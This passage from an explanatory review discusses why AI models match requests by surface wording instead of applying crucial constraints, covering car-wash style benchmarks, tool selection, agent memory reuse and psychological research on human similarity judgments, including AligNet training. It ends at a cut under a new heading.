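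With a prompt to list conditions, GPT-5.4 chose the demanding action 0.4 percentage points more often when the constraint held and 4.9 points more often when it did not, so its selectivity fell by 0.044. Testing only the first version of each question would have missed this drop. The small gain when the constraint held is surprising, since GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the presence constraints and had room to improve.

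A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 then often answered as if the constraint always applied, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

On HOB, listing conditions raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%, and Llama 4 Scout's share from 51.2% to 57.8%. But Llama's gain came largely from questions without a hidden constraint, where its score rose from 28.4% to 58.2%. On questions with a hidden constraint, its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

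Pairing alone does not explain why HOB and CORE-100 disagree, because GPT-5.4's HOB scores rose on both kinds of question. The two tests also differ in wording, answer format and grading, and Li and colleagues could not isolate the cause.

Grading can make correct answers look wrong. GPT-5.4 graded 480 CORE-100 answers whose correctness the researchers already knew. When they gave it only the question, the right answer and the response, it made no mistakes. When they also described the constraint from the other version of the pair, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to constraint-free questions as wrong. It applied the constraint where it didn't belong, much as the models it was grading had done.

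Three of the same researchers, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), reported far more harm from similar prompts in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, which compared accuracy on questions with and without the constraint. On average, each kind of prompt widened the gap between the two by more than 40 percentage points, while accuracy with the constraint improved by less than 4 points. On the validated CORE-100 pairs, the three main prompts changed selectivity by less than 6 points in every case. The larger figure therefore needs confirmation, and differences in grading might explain part of it.

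### Knowing a fact and applying it

A model might recommend walking because it doesn't know that a car wash needs a car, or because it knows this but doesn't use it. Follow-up questions can help tell the two apart. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in all 20 attempts at the bare question, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. The model corrected itself 19 times. The follow-up was a strong hint, but the model still had to work out what was wrong with its advice. Hints similarly helped people with the tumour problem. The models in LUCid could use a fact about the user when someone stated it, but rarely when the models had to find it themselves.

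Li and colleagues tested more carefully whether stating a constraint helps, by adding either a clause that gave the constraint or an irrelevant clause of similar length. Llama 4 Scout was right 16 percentage points more often with the relevant clause than with the irrelevant one, and GPT-OSS-120B was right 12 points more often. Irrelevant clauses had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the content of the relevant clause.

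Models sometimes identify a problem with a request but comply anyway. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models requests that were impossible as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with numbers that made them look like calculation problems. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to produce a plan 54.8% of the time. GLM-5.1 did so only 27.1% of the time, and in another 44.0% of cases it identified the problem but still complied.

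Wu's team reports that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising the problem, but that figure excludes the cases in which it recognised the problem and declined. Including them lowers it to roughly 60%.

The researchers then took cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but complied, and asked those models about the underlying fact without the original task. The models gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their compliance in these cases. They may have treated the request as an instruction to follow regardless of its flaws.

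None of these percentages applies to ordinary requests, because Wu and colleagues tried each question on a strong model, rewrote those it handled well, and kept versions that it failed. They also found that telling models to check whether a task was feasible improved their scores. But all the tasks were infeasible, so the test didn't measure whether the same prompt would make models reject reasonable requests.

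Li, Krishnan and Padman trained a simple classifier to tell from an open-weight model's internal activity whether the model had received the version of a question with the constraint or the one without. The classifier was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. These figures are not strong evidence that the models knew about the constraint, because the two versions contain different words and the classifier might have detected those.

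They also recorded a model's internal activity on a question that stated the constraint and copied it into the model as it processed a question that did not. This multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 600 in Qwen3-14B but made almost no difference in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers conclude that GPT-OSS-20B represents the constraint but does not use it in the decision. The model may instead carry the relevant information in a part of the network that they did not copy.

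### Later models

Newer models often answer the original question correctly. In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 all chose driving. In another session Opper published, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended driving and GPT-5.5 recommended walking. Each result is a single answer from each model, and Opper's first trial showed how often a model's answer can change between attempts.

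Some models may also have learned this particular question. Claude Fable 5 called it "a classic trick question", and Marina Danilevsky, a scientist interviewed by IBM, said that such examples stop working once they spread online. A correct answer in late 2026 is therefore weak evidence that a model would notice the same constraint in an unfamiliar errand.

There seem to be no published CORE-100 results for the leading models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear whether they still over-apply constraints.

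### Choosing a tool by its description

An agent is a language model that can act through other software, for example by searching a calendar or placing an order. It usually chooses a tool in three steps:

1. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the inputs it needs.
2. The model writes the name of a tool and the values to send to it.
3. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result to the model.

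The model usually cannot see how a tool works, so it has to rely on the tool's name and description. Suppose a user asks whether it will rain tomorrow. A tool called "rain records" shares a word with the request but may contain only past weather, while one called "forecast" has the answer. If there are thousands of tools, a retriever often makes a shortlist first by comparing the request with the descriptions, so the wording affects both the shortlist and the model's choice from it.

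*BiasBusters* (2025) tested how seven models chose between tools that did the same job. Some models kept choosing one provider, and others favoured tools near the top of the list. The best predictor of a model's choice was how close the tool's name and description were in meaning to the request. Changing the descriptions changed the choices, even though the tools still did the same things.

This is good evidence that wording influences the choice, but not that it leads to wrong choices. When the tools work equally well, it is sensible to pick the one whose description best fits the request. This may be unfair to the other providers, but the user loses little. To test whether wording can outweigh function, researchers would need pairs of tools with nearly identical descriptions, only one of which can do the job.

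ToolRet, a benchmark from 2025, comes closer to measuring errors because it has right answers. It contains about 7,600 tasks and 43,000 tools, and a retriever has to find the tools each task needs. Retrievers that did well on ordinary document search did poorly on it, and their mistakes made agents less likely to complete the tasks. Training them further on tool retrieval examples helped. A request often describes a goal, while a tool's description explains an operation, so the two may have few words in common even when the tool is right for the request.

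### Reusing past episodes

Some agents keep a record of each task they complete, including the request, the steps they took and the result. When a new request arrives, the system searches for the most similar earlier requests and adds their records to the prompt as examples. This saves the agent from solving every problem from scratch, but the search usually relies on embeddings, so it can retrieve a task that sounds similar but needs a different solution.

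*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that the more closely a new request resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern it calls experience-following. If the stored solution was wrong, the agent tended to repeat the error and could then save the new mistake as another example. Some stored solutions that looked correct were also poor guides to later tasks. Adding and deleting records more selectively improved the agents' performance.

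Similar requests often need similar solutions, so the link between the two is not a fault in itself. The errors are clearer evidence of a fault, but they have two possible causes. The agent may have reused a recorded solution to the same problem that was already wrong, or it may have made a surface match and reused a solution that was correct for a different problem.

CORE-100 could help separate them. An agent could first solve the version of an errand in which walking is right and save the result. It would then receive the version that requires the car. The stored answer would be correct for the first version, and the two versions would be worded almost identically, so a wrong answer to the second would suggest that the agent had copied the solution without checking whether the crucial fact was the same. Researchers would also have to test the agent without the stored record to rule out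 that it would have failed anyway.

### Short choices and long tasks

A forced choice between two actions is easy to score, but it leaves out much of what a good adviser does. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot could recommend driving, mention that some car washes send someone to collect the car, or ask where the car is. The forced choice also ends with the first decision, whereas an agent with a longer task may discover and correct its mistake.

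Suppose an agent has to make 20 decisions and gets each one right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent and it can't correct them, it will finish the task without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). If it notices most of its errors and can undo them, it will succeed much more often. A test of single choices gives a rough estimate of the agent's accuracy on each decision but doesn't measure its ability to recover from errors.

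Agents can now complete many long tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, averaging roughly 40 minutes per task. The score doesn't show how many failures came from a missed constraint, or how often the agent missed one but corrected the mistake and succeeded. Researchers could find out by changing one crucial fact in a long task and comparing the agent's actions in the two versions.

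Short tests may not even identify the best model for other short tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared models' scores on tests of common sense with their scores on other language tasks, such as understanding indirect requests. The top three models on a commonsense test were often not the top three on the other task. The average overlap between the two lists was never above 0.25, where overlap is the number of models on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Lists of three that share one model have an overlap of 0.2, and those that share two models have an overlap of 0.5.

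## Measuring human judgments of fit

CORE-100 counts an answer as right if at least four out of five people prefer it. Human judgment works as a standard only if people mostly agree with each other and would give the same answer if the question were worded differently. Psychologists have studied both conditions for decades, usually by asking people how similar things are.

### Shared and distinctive features

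Embeddings treat similarity as closeness, which is the same in both directions. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that people's judgments often don't work like this, and proposed comparing lists of features instead. If object a has the features A and object b has the features B, their similarity is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A ∩ B are the features both objects have, A − B those only a has, and B − A those only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. When people judge how similar a is to b, Tversky expected them to focus on a, which makes α larger than β.

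Suppose that the features a parasol shares with an umbrella have a prominence of 4. The parasol's own features add up to 1 and the umbrella's to 3, because people know more about umbrellas. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the two directions give different answers:

parasol to umbrella: 4 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 2.75

umbrella to parasol: 4 − 0.5 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = 2.25

A parasol is more like an umbrella than an umbrella is like a parasol. Cosine similarity cannot represent this asymmetry because it gives the pair the same score in either order.

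Tversky tested the prediction on Israeli students. Given a choice of wording, 66 out of 69 preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China rather than the reverse. Two other groups of 77 rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the two groups seeing each pair in opposite orders, and gave higher ratings on average when the more prominent country came second. The asymmetry also appeared in a task without such sentences, which suggests it is not just a habit of speech. People saw two letters for about a thousandth of a second each and judged whether they were the same. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the reference letter contained the other one, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the reference letter.

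These differences are modest, and Tversky accepted that symmetry is a useful approximation in many settings. The formula also predicted ordinary ratings well. One group rated the similarity of 12 vehicles, such as a bus and a sled, and another group listed the vehicles' features. Shared and distinctive features, weighted by how often people mentioned them, correlated at 0.87 with the ratings. People's judgments are therefore fairly predictable when the set of objects and the question stay the same.

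Changing the question can change how much weight people give to shared and distinctive features. Tversky asked 30 people which pair of countries was more similar, and 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. He asked another 30 which pair was more different, and 70% chose the two Germanys again. People knew a lot about both Germanys, so they could think of many shared features when asked about similarity and many distinctive ones when asked about difference.

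### Austria's neighbours on the list

Tversky also argued that the other options affect how similar two things seem. He asked two groups of 35 people which of three countries was most like Austria:

| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

He proposed that people sort the countries into groups and then give more weight to the features they grouped them by. He asked other people to split each set of four countries into two pairs, and 60% paired Austria with Sweden when the set included Poland, while 96% paired Austria with Hungary when it included Norway instead.

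Vote-splitting is a simpler explanation. Someone who thinks of Austria as rather Nordic has to choose Sweden in the first set but can choose Sweden or Norway in the second. Sweden got 49% of the choices in the first set, and Sweden and Norway together got 40% in the second. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Across Tversky's 20 pairs of sets, swapping the third option shifted choices by an average of 9 percentage points. *Features of similarity*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a 2014 study by Evers and Lakens that found an average shift of 4.75%. After they ruled out vote-splitting, the remaining shift was only 0.41%, which was not statistically significant. The famous Austria example is therefore weak evidence that context changes similarity itself.

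### A coin, a pizza and something in between

People can judge an object to be more like one kind of thing but categorize it as another, so a test of similarity may not show whether they see two things as the same kind. In a 1989 study, the psychologist Lance Rips described a round object three inches across, halfway between a US quarter (one inch) and the smallest pizza that participants could imagine (five inches). Most people asked to categorize the object said it was a pizza, since the law fixes the size of a quarter but pizzas vary. Most people asked to judge similarity said it was more like a quarter.

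Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment in 1994 and added a version in which the object was also silver-coloured. Thibaut and Dupont (1997), in *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments*, give the results, which cover the pizza and other categories whose members vary in size:

| Experiment | Placed the object in the variable category | Judged it more similar to that category |
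|---|---|---|
| Rips, size only | 63% | 31% |
| Smith and Sloman, size only | 67% | 50% |
| Smith and Sloman, with a typical feature of the fixed category | 23% | 26% |

The gap between the two judgments was smaller in the repeat and disappeared when the object was silver. People called the silver object a quarter, even though no quarter is three inches across. So a typical surface feature can override a rule in people too, at least when they have only a short description.

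Thibaut and Dupont suspected that the materials had blurred the difference, so they taught 22 students two categories of invented shapes. The arrangement of four "legs" always identified the category. A more striking feature, the shape of the top, appeared on six of the ten members. The students then saw new shapes with the legs of one category and the top of the other. Ten of the 11 students in one group sorted these by their legs but judged their similarity by their tops.

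In the other group, each striking top had also appeared on one member of the wrong category during training. Only two of those 11 students gave conflicting answers. The group still sorted by the legs, but most of its members also judged similarity by the legs. Two exceptions among 20 examples were apparently enough to make students give the striking feature less weight.

Rips concluded that categorising and judging similarity are different processes. Thibaut and Dupont think they are the same process applied to different features. Either way, a model that matches people's similarity ratings may have learned to focus on striking features as people do, when the developer wanted it to categorise things as people do.

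### Background knowledge and differences between people

In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985), Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin gave a more general reason to doubt that similarity can serve as the standard. Like Goodman, they thought that how similar two things are depends on the task and the setting. They argued that people use their theories of how the world works to decide which features count. If a party guest jumps into the swimming pool fully dressed, others may conclude that he is drunk because drunkenness would explain it, even though jumping into pools isn't a typical feature of drunk people.

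The argument fits the car wash question well. A person works out that the car's location matters from knowing what washing a car involves, not from the words "car" and "wash" themselves. By the ugly duckling theorem, any judgment of similarity needs weights, and background knowledge can supply them. But the account is harder to test than Tversky's formula, because nobody can write down all of a person's relevant knowledge in advance and calculate what they will say.

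It also suggests that people with different habits and experience will weigh features differently. In *Is It Culture or Is It Language?* (2004), Ji, Zhang and Nisbett gave people sets of three words, such as *monkey*, *panda* and *banana*, and asked which two were most closely related, a question with no single correct answer. Chinese participants were more likely than European Americans to choose by relationship, pairing *monkey* with *banana* because monkeys eat bananas, while European Americans were more likely to choose by kind, pairing *monkey* with *panda*.

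### The odd-one-out task

The largest set of human similarity judgments available to compare with models comes from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of objects. Martin Hebart and colleagues showed people three photographs at a time and asked them to pick the one least like the other two, without telling them what kind of likeness to look for. The task avoids rating scales, which different people use in different ways, and the third photograph gives some context for comparing the other two.

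Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, used 1.46 million of these judgments, which came from 5,301 online workers. There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three objects out of 1,854, so the judgments cover little more than one set in a thousand. Researchers fill in the rest with a statistical model. It gives every object a list of numbers, none of them negative, and takes the dot product of two lists as the objects' similarity. The chance that people pick object k as the odd one out depends on how similar the remaining two, i and j, are:

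P(k is odd) = e^(sᵢⱼ) / (e^(sᵢⱼ) + e^(sᵢₖ) + e^(sⱼₖ))

Suppose the first number stands for having a canopy and the second for rain, and that the umbrella is (1, 1), the parasol (2, 0) and the raincoat (0, 1). The similarity is 2 between the umbrella and parasol, 1 between the umbrella and raincoat, and 0 between the parasol and raincoat. The formula gives the raincoat a 67% chance of being the odd one out, the parasol 24% and the umbrella 9%.

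The numbers have no meaning at first. A training procedure adjusts them to predict people's choices while pushing most of them toward zero. Researchers then look at the objects that score highest on each dimension and name the dimension accordingly, for example "animals", "food" or "vehicles". A method called VICE found 45 dimensions in the THINGS judgments, and they predict about 64% of the choices correctly.

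### Why a perfect score is impossible

Whether a score of 64% is poor depends on how much people disagree. Nearly everyone picks the candelabra as the odd one out when shown a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but there is no obvious answer for a knife, a table and a candelabra. If 15 of 25 people pick the table, seven the knife and three the candelabra, the best possible model predicts "table" and is right 60% of the time.

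Hebart's team collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 sets of three pictures and estimated that no model could exceed 67.2% accuracy on average. Guessing gives 33.3%, so VICE gets about 90% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. If the researchers simply averaged the share of the most popular answer, the ceiling is slightly too high, because even when three pictures are equally odd, the most popular choice among 25 people will get about 43% of the votes by chance.

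The ceiling also differs from the rate at which two people agree. If people split 60%, 30% and 10%, a model can be right at most 60% of the time, but two people chosen at random will agree only 46% of the time. The 67.5% agreement that Wang and colleagues found between pairs of raters therefore reflects more consensus than a ceiling of 67.2% does, probably in part because the researchers specified the respect in which the images should differ.

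### How models compare without special training

Muttenthaler and colleagues determined a model's answer by comparing its embeddings of the three photographs using cosine similarity. The two most similar photographs form the pair, and the third is the odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of sets in which the model's choice matches the human choice.

Networks that were better at classifying ImageNet photographs were hardly any better at matching people's judgments (correlation 0.099). Increasing the number of parameters did not consistently help, and changing the network's design made little difference. The loss function and the training data mattered more. ResNet-50 networks trained with different losses got quite different scores, and models trained on captioned images or very large photograph collections generally did better than those trained on ImageNet alone. For vehicles,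 however, the models trained on captioned images were among the worst.

The most useful comparison for absurd errors uses the sets on which VICE predicts that almost everyone agrees. Models trained on ImageNet got a substantial number of these wrong, but the models trained on captions, and one trained on about three billion photographs, made almost no errors. Much of the gap between these stronger models and the human ceiling must therefore come from sets on which people disagree, where a different choice may be unusual but is hardly absurd.

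A single score doesn't show which features a model used. To find out, Florian Mahner, Hebart and others broke a few networks' similarities down into dimensions like those from the human judgments. In their 2025 paper, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, they found that the networks' dimensions were mostly visual, such as colour or texture, rather than semantic, such as being an animal.

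Mahner, Lam and colleagues extended this to 162 models and 22,248 photographs in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (May 2026). They described each model by 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension appeared in the other models. People then looked at the top 64 photographs for each of about a thousand dimensions and judged what the photographs had in common. Of the most widely shared dimensions, 80% were about a concept, or a concept and an appearance together. Only 4% made no sense to the raters, compared with 78% of the dimensions specific to one model.

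The shared half of a model's dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out choices more accurately than the other half did (42% versus 37%). Both figures are close to chance, but each comes from only 25 dimensions extracted from a much larger embedding, so neither is a fair measure of a whole model.

A model can contain conceptual dimensions without relying on them much, so this does not necessarily contradict the 2025 result. Mahner and colleagues found almost no link between how widely a dimension was shared across models and how much it contributed to a model's similarity scores. Dimensions that no other model had, which people mostly could not interpret, contributed just as much. A network may therefore encode that two photographs both show animals and still score them as dissimilar, because other features carry as much weight in the cosine.

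Language models can also do the odd-one-out task. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Changde Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million choices from a text model and a model that also accepts images. They extracted 66 dimensions from each model's choices, many of them easy to interpret, and the objects clustered by meaning much as they do in the human data. These models can therefore choose by concept when asked to compare three things. This doesn't show that a search system built on such a model would rank by concept as well, because taking the cosine of two embeddings is a different test from asking for a choice.

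### Figurative language

Agreement on average ratings can also hide disagreement about which things belong together. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had 211 students and several language models rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or sentimental each sentence was. The sentences included idioms, jokes and slang, along with altered versions such as "eat the bullet" for "bite the bullet".

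The researchers compared models with people in two ways. For surface agreement, they averaged the ratings for each type of sentence and correlated the models' averages with people's. For structure, they treated a sentence's 40 ratings as an embedding, measured the distances between sentences, and correlated the models' distances with people's. With the more detailed of two prompts, the overall results were:

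| Model | Surface agreement | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.19 |

All four models matched people's ratings better than they matched the structure behind those ratings, and this gap did not consistently shrink in larger Gemma models. The models did especially poorly on idioms, perhaps because an idiom's meaning has little to do with its words.

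Some of the gap may come from the method. Suppose people rate one joke 8 for sarcasm and another 4, and a model rates them 4 and 8. Both averages are 6, so surface agreement is perfect even though the model has confused the two jokes. Averages also smooth out random variation that remains in the distances between single sentences. The human baseline should correct for this, but Bollepally and colleagues report two different ranges for how well the structures of two groups of people match, 0.95 to 1.00 and 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-4's 0.64 is far below the first range but not very far below the second. With the simpler prompt, Llama scored higher on structure (0.49) than on surface agreement (0.31).

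Both measures come from ratings the models wrote, so they don't show how the models process figurative language internally. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

### What averaging hides

The THINGS dimensions describe an average over thousands of people. Suppose half of them always group the umbrella with the parasol and half always group it with the raincoat. In the average, the two pairs would be equally similar, though nobody judges them that way. A model that always matched by kind, choosing the parasol, would agree perfectly with half the people but score 50% overall, the same as a model that chose between the two at random. Low agreement can mean that people are careless, that the question is unclear, or that there are two sensible answers, and a ceiling based on agreement doesn't show which.

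Context can separate some of these cases. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The cart could go with the canoe because both are vehicles, or with the dog because the cart's picture also shows an animal. When the context was a photograph of a deer, the person chose the canoe as the odd one out, while a model with fixed embeddings chose the dog.

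Born and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment in which people saw a central photograph surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. They combined the two chosen photographs with each rejected one and counted the rejected one as the odd one out. Three standard vision models matched these choices 39% to 54% of the time without using the central photograph, and models trained to use it did better.

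The improvement is good evidence that one fixed similarity score is not enough to predict what people will choose. It is weaker evidence that context changes how people see the three photographs, because the original task was to compare each of them with the central one, and a model that never receives the central photograph cannot make that comparison. The conversion also assumes that the two chosen photographs resemble each other, though Born and colleagues acknowledge that the task never required this. A person might match an umbrella with a parasol and a raincoat for different reasons, without thinking that a parasol is much like a raincoat.

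Only one person answered each question in that experiment, so the data cannot show whether two people would have reacted to the deer in the same way, or whether the same person would have answered the same way a week later.

### Fit for a purpose

Even a model that reached the ceiling on THINGS might give poor advice, because the people who made those judgments had no purpose in mind. Someone packing for rain would pick the walking stick as the odd one out from an umbrella, a walking stick and a raincoat, but someone trying to hook down a hat would pick the raincoat. A forced choice among three pictures also doesn't let people record that none of the objects would do the job. For example, a battery of the wrong size is useless in a torch, however much it resembles the right one. Photographs of single objects leave out facts that can decide what a person should do, such as whether a shop is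 open.

Stating the purpose may make people agree more. On the practical questions in CORE-100, about 93% of the raters' answers were the intended ones, compared with 67% agreement in the THINGS data. The comparison is rough because the CORE-100 questions had two options instead of three and were written to have clear answers. A better test would show several groups of people the same three objects, give each group a different goal, and measure agreement within each group. If agreement rose, much of the disagreement in the THINGS data would be about what the question meant rather than about what fits. Researchers could then use the same judgments to test whether a model changes its choice when people do.

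## Training on human judgments and rebalanced data

Researchers also train models on human judgments of which things are alike, hoping that the models will then rely on the features people rely on. Another approach changes the training data or the loss so that using a particular shortcut no longer lowers the error. This approach needs no similarity judgments, but the developer usually has to know what the shortcut is.

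### Fitting embeddings to odd-one-out choices

The simplest way to use the judgments is to leave a trained network alone and adjust its embeddings. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this with the THINGS data, in which people picked the odd one out of three photographs. They multiplied each embedding x by a square table of numbers, W, and took the dot product of the results as the similarity of two photographs:

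sᵢⱼ = (Wxᵢ) · (Wxⱼ)

If a person picked photograph k as the odd one out, the model should give a high probability to i and j being the most similar pair. The loss is therefore

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log( e^(sᵢⱼ) / (e^(sᵢⱼ) + e^(sᵢₖ) + e^(sⱼₖ)) ) + λ‖W‖²

where n is the number of choices. The last term, λ times the sum of the squared entries of W, discourages extreme values.

Suppose the first number in an embedding stands for shape and the second for rain, and that the umbrella is (1, 1), the walking stick (2, 0) and the raincoat (0, 1). The umbrella's similarity is 2 with the stick and 1 with the raincoat. The model gives a 24% probability to the stick being the odd one out, so if a person picks the stick, the loss is 1.41. If W halves the first number and doubles the second, the umbrella's similarity becomes 0.5 with the stick and 4 with the raincoat, the probability rises to 95%, and the loss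 falls to 0.05. When W is a full table, it can also mix the numbers with each other.

W also improved the match with people on objects the researchers had not used to fit it, and on two other sets of judgments in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, applied a similar transformation to six pretrained vision models and raised their odd-one-out accuracy by an average of 13.7 percentage points. One classifier rose from 34.7%, barely above guessing, to 50.1%.

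W can only rescale and recombine numbers that the network already computes, so much of the information people use must have been in the embeddings from the start, outweighed by other features. Some of that information was probably missing, since Muttenthaler's team could easily recover concepts related to food and animals but not those related to sport or royalty.

An embedding of 768 numbers needs a W with about 590,000 entries, which gives the fit a lot of freedom. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the model that scores best after such a fit is the most human-like one. They fitted 20 vision models to the THINGS choices and used one of them to generate artificial choices, with as much disagreement as people show. They then fitted all 20 models to the artificial choices from scratch. The model that had generated the choices should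 have predicted them best, but it did so less than 80% of the time, even with millions of choices, partly because fitting changed which photographs the models treated as similar. A high score after fitting is good evidence that developers can make a model predict people's choices, but weaker evidence that the model resembled people before fitting.

### AligNet

The THINGS judgments cover only one photograph of each object, and collecting more is expensive. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, therefore used a model to produce millions of extra judgments. Their method, AligNet, works as follows:

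1. Take a large vision model as the teacher and fit a transformation of its embeddings to the THINGS data. Instead of single choices, use estimates of how people's answers would divide among the three options, so that the teacher also learns which sets are hard.
2. Use the teacher to embed about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and sort them into 500 clusters.
3. Draw 10 million sets of three, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. Three photographs drawn at random would usually have little in common.
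4. Record the probability that the teacher gives to each of the three possible pairs.
5. Train other models, the students, to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original parameters.

Step 5 is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Its loss for each set is

loss = Σ p × log(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's. If the teacher gives the three pairs 70%, 20% and 10% and the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%, the loss is about 0.18. It is zero when the two agree exactly. A student therefore has to copy the teacher's doubts as well as its first choice.

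The teacher matched 61.7% of people's choices on held-out THINGS data, where the ceiling is about 67%. To test the students, the researchers collected a new set of judgments, called Levels, from 473 people. It has three kinds of odd-one-out questions:

| Photographs in each set | Original models | After AligNet | Human reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
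| From within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one class, one from another | 70.4% to about 93% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The gains were largest for broad categories, where the worst of the original models had done little better than guessing. In one original classifier, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because they shared textures, colours or backgrounds. After AligNet, which was meant to shift models from surface similarity to conceptual fit, lizards were close to other animals.

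The students also became less certain about questions that people took longer to answer. For broad categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times was at most 0.18 before training and about 0.5 afterwards.

Two of the published figures may be wrong. The paper reports that one large classifier scored 93.67% on the class questions before training and 93.24% afterwards, a drop, but it also reports a relative improvement of 0.62%. A starting score of 92.67% would match that improvement, so 93.67% may be a misprint. The paper also reports that the model DINOv1 scored 62.92% within categories both before and after training. If that is correct, AligNet did not improve DINOv1's score within categories.

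### Beating human reliability

AligNet models scored higher than human reliability on two of the three kinds of question. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues explain in their 2024 preprint that they measured human reliability by setting aside one person's answer at a time and checking whether it matched the majority of the others. They also compared a model's answer with the majority, but a model doesn't have one person's quirks or lapses of attention, so it can match the majority more often than a person does.

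If people's answers split 60%, 30% and 10%, a person drawn at random matches the majority 60% of the time, but a model that always gives the most popular answer matches it every time. Such a model has learned what most people choose, which is easier to do consistently than being a typical person. (On the THINGS test, by contrast, the model has to predict individual answers, so disagreement between people limits its score.)

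Models can therefore score above human reliability on Levels. The best model, at 68.6%, still disagreed with the majority on nearly a third of the questions about broad categories. Some of those majorities may be narrow, and different participants might have favored a different answer.

### Effects on other tasks

Training models to agree with human judgments can also help them classify images, which makes it more useful to developers. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested several models on ten image collections with only one labelled example per class. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases, and DINOv2, a model trained without labels, improved 2.7-fold on pictures of pets.

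The aligned models also did better when the test data differed from the training data. In the four BREEDS tests, a classifier is trained on some members of a category and tested on others, such as different breeds of dog. Every model tested improved on all four. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. That was a 1.6-fold increase, which implies a rise from about 16% to about 25%, so that model still got most of the photographs wrong.

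These results are encouraging because the students had no training on these changes in conditions. But none of the tests deliberately pairs an object with a misleading background, so they don't show that AligNet would help with a waterbird on land. A person comparing photographs without a stated purpose might well group two birds by the forest behind them.

Mahner and colleagues later compared nine AligNet models with their originals. The aligned models matched 57.9% of people's THINGS choices, compared with 48.0% for the originals. They also better predicted activity in part of the visual system in two macaques, with an average correlation of 0.404 compared with 0.352. The monkey data are the more convincing test, because AligNet's teacher had learned from the THINGS choices. The study isn't fully independent, because its first author belongs to the same Berlin research group as some of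 AligNet's authors, and the paper thanks one of them for discussions.

### When closer agreement costs something

Matching human similarity judgments does not always help with a task, as in the 8 of 40 cases that showed no improvement. In earlier work that the AligNet paper describes, one transformation matched people slightly better than an alternative but did worse on other tasks. Dorszewski and colleagues warn that training only for agreement can make a model unlearn properties that the odd-one-out task doesn't require. They didn't test this, but it is plausible. For example, a model can do well on THINGS without being able to tell two species of sparrow apart, but a birdwatching app needs that ability.

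Their own results were mixed. They measured how closely the embeddings grouped members of a category, such as animals, by starting at one member, moving through neighbouring embeddings, and counting how many items along the way belonged to the same category. Fitting the embeddings to human choices raised this measure by 3.1 points on average in the pretrained models, but lowered it slightly in most of the models that developers had already fine-tuned to classify photographs.

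The penalties in these methods are meant to limit such damage. AligNet, for instance, penalizes any transformation of its teacher's numbers other than rescaling them all equally, which helps keep each photograph's nearest neighbours the same.

Training on human judgments can also teach a model people's errors. In Thibaut and Dupont's experiment, students correctly sorted shapes by their legs but judged their similarity by a more striking feature. A model trained on those similarity judgments would learn to favour the striking feature.

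### Training for context and for individuals

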